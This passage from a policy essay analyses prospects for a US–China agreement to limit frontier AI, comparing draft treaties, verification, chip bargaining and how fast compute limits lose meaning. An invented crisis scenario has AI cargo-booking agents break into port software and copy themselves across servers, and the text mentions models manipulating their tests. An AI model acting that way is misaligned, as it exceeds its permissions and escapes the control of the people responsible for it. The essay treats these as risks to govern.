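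The two governments have also handled AI and trade together. Their teams discussed AI during economic and trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Bessent has been the leading American official on both subjects. This could help, because a negotiator responsible for both can offer concessions on one in return for concessions on the other. But a quarrel over tariffs could also end the AI talks. The truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed to keep it going, but a more detailed Reuters report carried by AsiaOne said a decision would probably wait until their December meeting in Miami.

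A thaw in relations seems to have made it easier for the United States and China to start talking, though fear of Anthropic's Mythos model also played a part. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the analyst Lizzi Lee writes that Beijing first suspected that Americans were hyping Mythos, then began to worry that American companies would build such tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. The 2026 meetings cannot show whether a thaw is enough for a substantive agreement, because neither side has been asked to give anything up.

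### Wagman's pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), she argues that a pact should be designed for a world without trust. Her case has five premises:

1. A government can afford restraint only if it is confident enough that its rival is restrained too.
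2. The United States and China do not trust each other and will not soon agree on surveillance, censorship or military uses of AI.
3. Both would nevertheless lose if AI escaped human control or enabled a catastrophic biological or cyber attack.
4. They can agree in advance on warning signs, and on which steps in development to slow or pause when dangerous capabilities approach faster than safeguards.
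5. Perfect verification is impossible, but complying is rational if cheating is sufficiently easy to detect and sufficiently costly.

The premise about confidence matches the result of the earlier game. The claim about shared losses is convincing for loss of control but weaker for cyberattacks, because both governments want to keep their own cyberweapons.

The warning signs are harder to agree on than Wagman suggests. They include rapid growth in the AI research that AI does on its own, attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual increases in computing power. American companies are ahead, so they would probably reach most of these signs first. If only the country that reached a sign had to slow down, China could catch up, and Washington would object. If both had to slow down, China would remain behind. Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says that Chinese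 strategists are generally wary of agreements with a technologically superior country, partly because of the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century. Wagman wants governments to negotiate when to slow down instead of how fast to develop AI, but they would still have to settle which country is allowed to end up ahead.

The usual objection to her last premise is that detecting cheating requires access that rivals refuse to give. Many of the warning signs are visible only inside companies, and Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to model weights or training processes. American companies would presumably object to Chinese inspectors too. Wagman accepts that independent evaluators inside a company are not enough to reassure a foreign government.

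The amount of access needed for verification depends on what the parties promise. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, many agreements could probably be verified without speculative technology, some with existing hardware. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting calls for scientists from several countries to develop independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets.

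China also accepts some foreign inspectors already. *Local detours on a narrow path* cites IAEA inspections in China's civil nuclear industry. That precedent is rather weak, because China chooses which plants to offer for inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent, because the United States and China both let international inspectors into private chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets, although neither country considers those plants the key to future military power.

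The access problem therefore favours starting with promises that outsiders can check, as in the partial test ban. SALT I took this approach, but satellites could count only launchers, not the warheads inside each missile, so the agreement froze launchers and both sides kept adding warheads. A limit on large data centres might likewise miss the automation of research, which worries Wagman more.

*I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026) describes a US–China understanding as "essential, but not sufficient" and calls for a broader coalition, such as the G20, to apply pressure. To deter cheating, Wagman proposes a system modelled on her former employer, in which panels of independent experts would judge companies and states. Those that complied would get market access and cooperation, while others would face escalating costs.

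The Financial Action Task Force has changed many national laws without a treaty, largely by publishing lists of deficient countries, which makes foreign banks wary of them. But it has never listed the United States or China, and it did not blacklist Russia even when it suspended Russia's membership in 2023. A coalition could probably impose heavy economic losses on a small state that cheated, but it is hard to see who would cut either AI superpower off from the world's markets. In practice, each would have to deter the other from cheating by threatening to resume the race.

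### Chips as a bargaining asset

Access to advanced chips is the most obvious thing Washington could offer in return for Chinese restraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verified limit on AI is worth 6 to the United States and −2 to China, while easier access to chips is worth −3 to the United States and 5 to China. Each measure leaves one side worse off, so the two countries wouldn't agree to either alone, but together the measures give each side a gain of 3. This mutual gain is the best argument for linking issues. But the package would be fragile, because China would have a reason to abandon the AI limit if a later president stopped the chip sales.

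The two governments already bargain this way over trade. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed in the 2025 truce to effectively eliminate its export controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chip companies.

China may not concede much for the chips on offer, though. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had placed few orders. Lee explains that Chinese AI companies want the computing power, but security officials fear dependence on American technology. China might value better chips or chipmaking machines more, but they would also help it more in a race if the agreement failed. Such a trade makes sense only if inspectors can find and count the chips afterwards.

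Chip controls are also an obstacle because they give Chinese officials a reason to doubt American motives. Chinese diplomats objected to them at the Geneva talks in 2024. A column in Jewish World Review argues that the difficulty is now persuading Chinese officials that safety is not "another name for holding China back", rather than convincing China to take AI risks seriously. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo warns that each new control invites retaliation and does not create stable leverage.

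The way governments link issues may also matter, because a public demand can make a concession humiliating even when the other side wants the reward. In the 1970s, Congress tied normal trade with the Soviet Union to freer emigration, mainly for Jews. Moscow rejected the trade agreement in January 1975 and let fewer Jews leave that year than the year before.

For now the controls seem to hinder an agreement more than they help it. Washington tightened them just before Shenzhen and has not publicly offered to relax them in return for limits on AI. Bessent instead called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An administration that wanted a deal could still offer to relax the controls, but that offer will be worth less to China as its own chips improve.

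### Starting without the two powers

Other countries could write a treaty first and hope that the United States and China join later, but the precedents are discouraging. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, but the United States, China and Russia did not. When the treaty banning nuclear weapons entered into force in 2021, no nuclear-armed state was a party to it.

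A few smaller countries do have leverage over AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. But the Netherlands and especially Taiwan rely on the United States for their security, so they are unlikely to use that leverage against it. The G7 group of rich democracies is not a reliable leader either. Lawfare reports that it has scaled back its concern with AI safety and shifted its messaging towards prosperity.

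Smaller countries can contribute more by doing technical groundwork. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* cites the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research, as a useful contribution from states that do not control frontier AI. Some rules have already converged without a treaty. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that California, New York and China all have rules on reporting serious AI incidents. Other governments could work out a common definition of a serious incident, which Washington and Beijing could then adopt for their channel.

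## Drafting agreements before a crisis

A prepared agreement is a treaty text or set of clauses that governments draft before a crisis so that they can adopt it quickly. Officials in a crisis have little time to invent rules and tend to use what already exists, as they did with the IAEA's guidelines after Chernobyl and the ozone convention after the discovery of the ozone hole. A prepared agreement on AI would include a common definition of a serious incident.

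Wilkinson and colleagues add the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. The United States had a full draft ready years before enough governments supported it. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs, and other governments came to support the amendment over the next three years, without a disaster to prompt them. A draft can therefore be useful whatever makes an agreement possible, but it mainly saves time on writing the agreement rather than on persuading governments to support it.

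Wilkinson and colleagues think a text is ready in this sense only if governments already agree, at least in general terms, on its main obligations and wording. It should have modules that negotiators can match to the crisis, and existing bodies should be able to enforce it. They would postpone the most contentious questions about enforcement, cost and sovereignty. This makes drafting easier before a crisis but leaves the hardest bargaining until one occurs.

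### Four proposals compared

A usable draft agreement has to define what it covers, set limits and specify who checks compliance. It also has to establish what triggers stricter duties, which states must join before it takes effect, whether any duties apply sooner, and how the parties can amend or leave it.

The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Scholefield and colleagues list the provisions of a "conditional" treaty, under which development above a threshold may continue unless auditors find the risk unacceptable. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, explain how to design a framework convention that protocols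 can be added to later. Finke assumes a limit much like MIRI's and asks how that limit should end.

| Clause | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Villalobos and Maas | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training, chips and research that could lead to superintelligence | General-purpose models above a threshold, ideally including military ones | Most international AI issues, with bans on the most dangerous systems | Computing power used in training |
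| Threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, approval needed above 10²² | Safety institutes set it | Left to negotiators | A limit that rises in steps |
| Inspectors | American and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body | Safety institutes, accredited auditors, perhaps an international body | An existing or new international institution | Not specified |
| Trigger for stricter duties | Worrying results during monitored training | A finding of unacceptable risk | New protocols | Not covered |
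| Who must join | The United States and China first | The United States and China | As many states as possible | NATO members and China, by assumption |
| Amendment | By consensus of the United States and China | Safety institutes revise the threshold | Protocols on a set timetable | A new organisation proposes when to relax the limit |
| Exit | 12 months' notice, and surrender or disabling of large chip clusters | Not covered | Not covered | Five-year term, 4 months' notice |
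| Political will assumed | Leaders who fear extinction | A change in how people see the risk, perhaps after concrete harm | Agreement on a few issues, which can grow | Fear comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s |

### Definitions and thresholds

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that ability, so their draft agreement treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

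The limits are on the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. Owners would also have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) into a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week for a run of 10²² operations and about two years for one of 10²⁴. Someone who stayed under the chip limit would therefore find it hard to break the training limit.

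The training limit would go out of date quickly, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. By that estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations in late 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ a year earlier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they described as near the state of the art in August 2025, used that much computation. The limit has therefore lost most of its safety margin in a year. Their ban on research into better training methods is meant to prevent this, but it can't do so before the agreement takes effect.

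Scholefield and colleagues found proposed compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. An agreement drafted in advance should probably leave the number blank and specify how to choose it. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it.

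### Inspections and triggers

Under the same draft, inspectors from both countries must give written approval for every training run above 10²² operations. Either country can also ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host must give access within 24 hours. But the council that orders these inspections starts with only two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, so each could block an inspection of its own sites.

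*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lets a majority of a 15-member council decide on inspections. The suspected country could not veto an inspection, but neither power would readily let other countries vote to send inspectors into its data centres.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, which both powers have accepted. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. But no state has ever requested one, perhaps because a request amounts to a public accusation. The rule would have to change for a council of two, for example by letting an inspection go ahead unless both members vote against it.

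The conditional treaty depends more on tests of the models. If safety institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, its government would have to make sure that development paused. But Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are immature, and they quote the British institute's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They do not explain what happens if an American institute and a Chinese one disagree. One solution would be a short automatic pause whenever either institute asks for one, with a limit on requests so that neither could use them to hold up a competitor.

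### When duties begin and end

None of the four proposals properly settles when an agreement would take effect. MIRI's draft gives countries 120 days after entry into force to register and consolidate their large chip clusters, but it has no article devoted to how the agreement enters into force. Drafters could make entry into force depend on ratification by both powers, and also have some duties apply provisionally from signature.

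Provisional application can last for decades. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main set of world trade rules, provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. An American president could generally apply an agreement provisionally only if existing law already allowed the government to carry out the obligations involved.

A draft should also settle what happens if the parties cannot agree later. MIRI's draft has no end date and requires both powers to consent to any loosening, so a deadlock keeps the limits in place. Under Finke's proposal, the agreement would end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two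 years or let it end. A country that wanted to resume the race would only have to refuse every proposal and wait for the agreement to end.

An expiry date makes an agreement easier to sign, particularly for a government that doubts the danger of AI. A first agreement could reasonably expire, as long as it required the parties to negotiate a successor well before then.

Finke chose four months' notice for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken about that long. If a country outside the agreement started to catch up, the parties would have time to respond. MIRI's twelve months would better protect a country that stays in when its rival leaves. But MIRI's draft also expects the departing country to give up or disable its large chip clusters first, and a government that left because it distrusted its rival would be very unlikely to do that. The draft authorises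 sabotage and even military strikes on data centres as a last resort. The parties promise in advance not to retaliate, but neither nuclear power could rely on that promise.

### How much political will each needs

Scher and colleagues say that the will to adopt their agreement does not exist. They suggest reaching it in stages, starting with declarations and exchanges of information. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles one of their second-stage measures. Washington and Beijing agreed on the channel without completing the first stage, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

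A framework convention needs the least agreement at the start, but its protocols can take decades. Villalobos and Maas note that the Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. The ozone treaties were much faster. For AI, they recommend a hybrid with detailed duties where states already agree, immediate verification, and a list of further protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. This looks like the most practical form for a first agreement. Deadlines force governments to return to the subject after public interest has faded, although they cannot guarantee agreement.

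### What else to prepare

A draft agreement cannot stop an incident or establish what caused it, so Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give their AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, with secure funding and staff close to political leaders. The institutes already have agreements with AI companies that give them access other public bodies lack.

Governments would also prepare emergency powers triggered by agreed conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies and temporarily restrict an AI system, within limits set by courts and transparency rules. Such triggers take some decisions away from people who have reasons to delay. For example, a rule that halted any test after unauthorised access would have required OpenAI's staff to stop when they noticed suspicious activity before the Hugging Face break-in. But if a trigger is too sensitive, it will cause so many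 false alarms that people start looking for ways around it.

The Chatham House plan includes private lines between leaders and between technical experts, so they can talk away from public pressure. It also covers technical means of intervention, such as a "circuit breaker" that interrupts a model when it begins to produce dangerous output and a "kill switch" that shuts a system down. These work best on systems that a company still controls, and would do little about copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

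Finally, governments would practise explaining an incident to the public as a shared threat, and would investigate its causes together. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest starting with teams of experts from allied countries, which already share intelligence. That is practical, but if a team of Western agencies blamed a Chinese system, Beijing would probably take the finding as an accusation. A US–Chinese agreement requires a Chinese institution to take part in the investigation from the beginning.

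### From an AI failure to a signature

Suppose a shipping company in Southeast Asia uses AI agents to book cargo. The agents are built on a Chinese open-weight model and run on servers rented from an American company. The details and durations are invented, and they are fairly favourable to an agreement, since neither China nor the United States can easily put all the blame on the other.

On day 1 the agents, which were told to avoid delays, break into port software and copy themselves to other servers. Container terminals in Los Angeles and Shanghai stop working. On day 2 Washington and Beijing use their incident channel. A form agreed in advance lists what each side should send, including the model involved, the servers affected and whether attempts to shut the agents down have worked. This may save some hours. It still takes until day 9 for engineers to remove the copies and for investigators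 to agree on what happened.

In the second week the crisis becomes mainly political. American senators blame the Chinese model, and Chinese newspapers blame the American servers. The draft treaty does not help resolve this. On day 20 the two leaders speak and agree to send negotiators to Singapore.

The negotiators have a joint text by day 41. They keep the prepared clauses on reporting incidents, preserving records, confidentiality and exit. They drop a ban on large training runs, because the agents used an existing model and neither government wants the ban. They replace it with a new rule that no company may run more than a certain number of agents without a tested way to shut them all down. They also promise to negotiate a protocol on training within a year.

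They then spend six weeks arguing about that number and about who checks it. The draft describes several kinds of inspection but leaves the negotiators to choose between them. Beijing refuses to have American inspectors permanently in Chinese data centres, and Washington refuses to let the agreement cover military systems. On day 83 they agree that each government will inspect its own companies and that the other can request a limited number of visits. After two weeks of legal checks and translation, they sign on day 97.

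| Step | With a prepared text | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agents and establish the cause | 9 days | 9 days |
| Leaders agree to negotiate | 11 days | 11 days |
| Produce a joint text | 21 days | 150 days |
| Settle the disputed points | 42 days | 42 days |
| Check and translate the text | 14 days | 42 days |
| Total | 97 days | 254 days |

The prepared text saves 157 days, all of them in writing and checking. Producing a joint text in three weeks is optimistic but not absurd, since experts drafted the Chernobyl conventions in less than four. The agreement would count as substantive because it limits how companies use frontier AI, but it would not slow the development of more capable models.

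Suppose ratification in both countries takes another six months, until day 277, and companies then have 120 days to register their large groups of agents. The registers would be complete on day 397. If the registration duty applied provisionally from signature, they would be complete on day 217. The clause allowing this would save 180 days, more than the rest of the prepared text would save, provided American law already let the president impose the duty.

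### Objections to drafting in advance

A draft written in advance may not suit the crisis that occurs, especially if, as Leicht argues, governments keep changing their minds about what kind of issue AI is. MIRI's draft concentrates on preventing new and more capable models, so it would have done little about the agents in the scenario, which used a model that already existed. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause catastrophic harm simply by running, governments would also have to control its use, by more invasive means.

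Because drafters can't know which crisis will come, it helps to write several short texts instead of one long one. Clauses on notification, confidential information, inspection, amendment and exit would be useful after almost any incident. Only the prohibitions need separate versions, perhaps for biological misuse, escaped AI agents and military accidents. Drafting these takes little work compared with the delay it might prevent, although a crisis that nobody imagined would still need new rules.

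Another problem is that no government sponsors these drafts. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* states that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and that many of its numbers are guesses. By contrast, the United States sponsored the HFC draft, and the IAEA had published the nuclear guidelines. But a sponsor does not guarantee negotiations. In 1997, Costa Rica circulated at the UN a model nuclear weapons convention written by lawyers, scientists and campaigners, but the nuclear powers never used it as a basis for negotiations.

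This is the most serious objection, because it applies to every existing draft. The remedy is to involve American and Chinese officials early, in a personal capacity if necessary, and let them rewrite the text until it reads like their own. This is much of what Kingdon meant by softening. Governments can comment on a clause without promising to accept it. A draft that neither government has examined may still be a useful source of ideas, but probably won't save five months.

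People may also accuse the drafters of exploiting a disaster. The Bush administration faced this charge over the Patriot Act, which Congress passed within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which included surveillance powers that officials had sought before the attacks. Publishing a draft beforehand protects the drafters from the suspicion that they invented a danger to suit the moment, but people may still suspect them of waiting for one. They can reduce that suspicion by proposing only the clauses that would have prevented or limited the actual harm, and by admitting which of their other proposals the incident does not support. This may mean giving up the most ambitious proposals when attention is greatest. However, if they used a port failure to demand a ban on superintelligence, they could lose both the ban and the narrower clauses that the incident supports.

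The last objection is that frightened governments may adopt bad rules and then be unable to change them. Villalobos and Maas warn that a rushed treaty could lock in the law on AI for decades, because treaties among many states are hard to amend. MIRI's draft includes powers that governments could abuse, such as monitoring the employment of AI researchers. Scher and colleagues concede this, but argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny.

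Drafting early avoids the haste of a crisis and gives critics years to find mistakes, but this helps only if drafters invite criticism and governments read the result before signing. An expiry date offers limited protection because legislators can remove it. Congress gave sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act an end date of December 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. A first AI agreement should therefore leave out powers that would be harmful if they became permanent, even if it has an expiry date.

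## Whether the time for an effective agreement is running out

The United States and China could agree to limit frontier AI and then find that the limit no longer restrains much. People who warn that time for an agreement is running out often conflate whether governments will be willing to sign one with whether it would still work. Governments can become more willing to sign while the agreement they could reach becomes less effective.

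Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of both governments being willing to agree is 10 percent one year from now, 30 percent in three years and 50 percent in five, while the chance that a limit would still work falls from 80 percent to 50 to 20. If the two are independent, the chance of having both is 8 percent in one year, 15 percent in three and 10 percent in five. The best moment is then year three, when governments are still more likely than not to refuse. In reality the two are probably connected. For example, the leak of a very dangerous model could make governments willing and a limit useless at the same time.

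### What governments could lose

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that wanted to restrain AI development would still be able to. Peter Barnett works at MIRI, and the plan he considers is based on MIRI's draft agreement, which would limit training but let people keep using existing models. He lists fifteen developments that would make this plan harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could undo each one.

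| How hard to undo | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms, new kinds of AI or models that gain ability by running longer, the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, the release of an AI that can keep itself running |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips, the spread of chip production, training across many small sites, failed limits on research, dependence on AI, geopolitical changes such as a US–Chinese war |
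| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors, company influence, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement |

Three of the four reversible developments are political. A frightened government can drop its objections to inspectors within weeks, but it can't undo the discovery of a better training method. If political will recovered late, most of the technical losses would therefore remain.

Hardware is probably the easiest of the technical problems. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, which inspectors could find. Barnett worries about the absolute number of chips elsewhere, because smugglers, small buyers and military sites might together hold enough for a secret training run. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the power of untracked chips would grow almost eighteenfold in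 three years (2.6³), even if they remained the same small share of the total. Serious talk of a treaty could make the problem worse, because governments that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand.

A dangerous model would be much harder to contain. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build another model that could, or do either after modification. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A developer that deleted a model might have no way to prove it to a rival government. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training such models, because afterwards they would have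 to monitor even small groups of chips.

### How long a capability stays in a few hands

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gives some idea of how much time governments would have between the first dangerous model and its spread. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average gap between the best open and closed models at four months in May 2026. In October it put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Willison reported that when the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro this autumn, only one model had a higher score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

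Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. All these figures also exclude models that the leading companies have not released.

Even the longer gaps are short compared with the time needed to make a treaty. In the invented port crisis, cooperative leaders with a prepared text took 277 days, about nine months, to get from the incident to ratification. If the first dangerous closed model set off talks of that length, an equivalent open model could well be available before the talks ended. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year.

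The gap depends partly on policy, though. Moonshot chooses to publish its models, and Beijing could forbid it to publish the next one. Either government could slow this kind of spread on its own while the two negotiated.

### How fast AI is improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most alarming recent evidence on the pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's work on research probably explains most of the speedup. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check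 METR's reasoning.

Two more METR publications followed that month. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at how well OpenAI's models predict text after the first stage of training. The models' prediction error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

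Sceptics have reasonable alternative explanations. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Anthropic may have had the same one-time jump a year later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI fixed its problems with scaling up training and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that task lengths estimated from METR's benchmark at an 80 percent success rate are 33 times those estimated from OpenAI's data on its own work. Models also remain weak at some kinds of judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains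 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

If the sceptics are right, progress may stay at its new speed or slow down, which would leave diplomats more time. But better methods weaken a compute limit whether people or AI systems discover them.

### How long a compute limit keeps its meaning

MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Suppose that, when the ban takes effect, the smallest catastrophically dangerous model would need 10²⁶, an invented figure that leaves a hundredfold margin. If better methods divide the computation needed for a given ability by *r* each year, the limit keeps its meaning for

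log 100 / log *r* years.

After that, a developer could build a dangerous model without breaking the limit. Governments could lower the limit in response, but this would stop working once a dangerous model could be trained on unmonitored chips. The draft lets owners keep up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Running at full speed for a year, these could perform about 5 × 10²³ operations, 1/200 of what the dangerous model needs at the start.

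Estimates of *r* vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of roughly 3 or 4 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* presents 10 or more as possible. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation.

The latest evidence is indirect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that for Anthropic's overall rate of progress to double, the efficiency of its methods must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, because progress also depends on computing power. If efficiency used to improve threefold a year, tripling that pace would mean a 27-fold (3³) improvement a year.

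| Yearly fall in computation needed | Dangerous model fits under the limit after | 16 unmonitored chips are enough after |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 27-fold | 1.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |

On the latest evidence, a fixed limit would last about 17 months. A bigger initial margin would not extend that by much, since at a rate of 27-fold a year, making the margin ten times larger would add only eight months.

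These times could be too short, because the agreement would slow the progress that undermines it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that some methods save far more computation in large training runs than in small ones. Much of the measured progress might therefore not help someone who has to stay under a cap. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks algorithms might improve much more slowly if training runs could not keep growing. Catching up may also be easier than leading, since followers can learn from the leader's models. The 60-fold figure may therefore exaggerate how quickly anyone could reach a new level of ability.

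None of this helps before the agreement takes effect. Over the 277 days of the port crisis, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 2.3 at the slowest rate in the table and by 22 at the fastest. If negotiators settled the number at the start of the talks, it could be badly outdated by ratification.

A limit can also be based on the wrong measure. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on prediction error after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in this one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same prediction error but capability scores of 127 and 149. Such a limit would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

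### How political support could weaken

Governments may also become less willing to make an agreement as they rely more on AI. Armed forces that depend on frontier models will want to exempt their data centres from inspection, and rivals would then be unable to tell whether a military site was running an approved model or training a forbidden one. Barnett's plan reduces this problem by letting everyone keep using existing models, but generals who expect the enemy to cheat will still want better ones.

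AI companies are also gaining influence. Their election spending achieved little in the midterms, but private access to politicians may work better, as it seems to have done in May, when Trump postponed his order on AI reviews. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. As pension funds and small investors buy into AI companies, a treaty that limits growth will cost more voters money. But listing on the stock market also forces companies to disclose risks, and Anthropic told investors in its filing that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

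A growing American lead could remove Washington's reason to bargain. If China stays six months behind while progress doubles in speed, those six months become twice as large a gap in ability. In the earlier game, an American government that expected to gain 6 from a race preferred a perfectly verified treaty once the chance of disaster exceeded 3 percent. If it expected to gain 15, the chance would have to exceed 12 percent. So far, the Chinese models do not suggest that the lead is growing this way. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Moonshot as competing with the leading American companies despite far fewer resources.

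### Reasons to doubt that time is short

Concern among experts and company leaders rose quickly in 2026, so willingness may arrive sooner than this suggests. Hardware also looks easier to control than the spread of existing chips implies. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and Barnett himself thinks a new manufacturing process is unlikely to change this soon. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, about 85 percent of it in two years will come from chips that haven't been made yet. Governments could require those chips to report their location. The monitoring technology is improving, but Barnett says it still has to get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states.

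People have also announced last chances before and been wrong. In 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow warned that without limits on nuclear weapons, some of the bombs would go off within ten years. The superpowers kept building the weapons, but nobody used them in war, and the two sides signed the SALT I arms-limitation agreements in 1972. The AI pause that a 2023 open letter called for did not happen, and governments can still limit AI. Leicht argues that the policy window after ChatGPT opened before most of the truly dangerous capabilities existed, so advocates tried to regulate technology that nobody had built yet.

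The nuclear record is less comforting than it first appears. In 1946 the world probably did have one of its last chances to stop a second country from getting the bomb, and that chance was gone once the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Later agreements had the more modest aims of restricting testing and the number of missiles. Similarly, limits on AI training may become useless while rules on military use or incident reporting still work. The comparison is imperfect, though, because governments could count missiles, and missiles could not copy themselves as AI systems might.

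Acting too early is also risky. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that international restraint could concentrate power, give authoritarian governments an advantage or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. It still favours trying hard to keep the option of restraint.

### Why nobody may notice the point of no return

The point of no return is the time after which an agreement could no longer prevent the harm it was meant to prevent. Barnett thinks it may come without a reliable warning sign. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to test whether a system could set off a dangerous chain of AI research.

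Some of the decisive events would also happen in private. A company might train the first model able to automate research months before announcing it, and a spy might copy it without anyone noticing. Even specialists can misjudge the current pace. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress this year by only 15 to 30 percent, while METR's central estimate was about 100 percent.

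This weakens the usual argument for waiting, that governments will know more later. They probably will, but that helps only if they can still act on what they learn. Anyone who wants to wait for proof that a model is dangerous also has to allow for the time a treaty takes. If talks and ratification take nine months and open-weight models are four months behind, governments would have to start at least five months before the first dangerous model exists to finish before open-weight models catch up.

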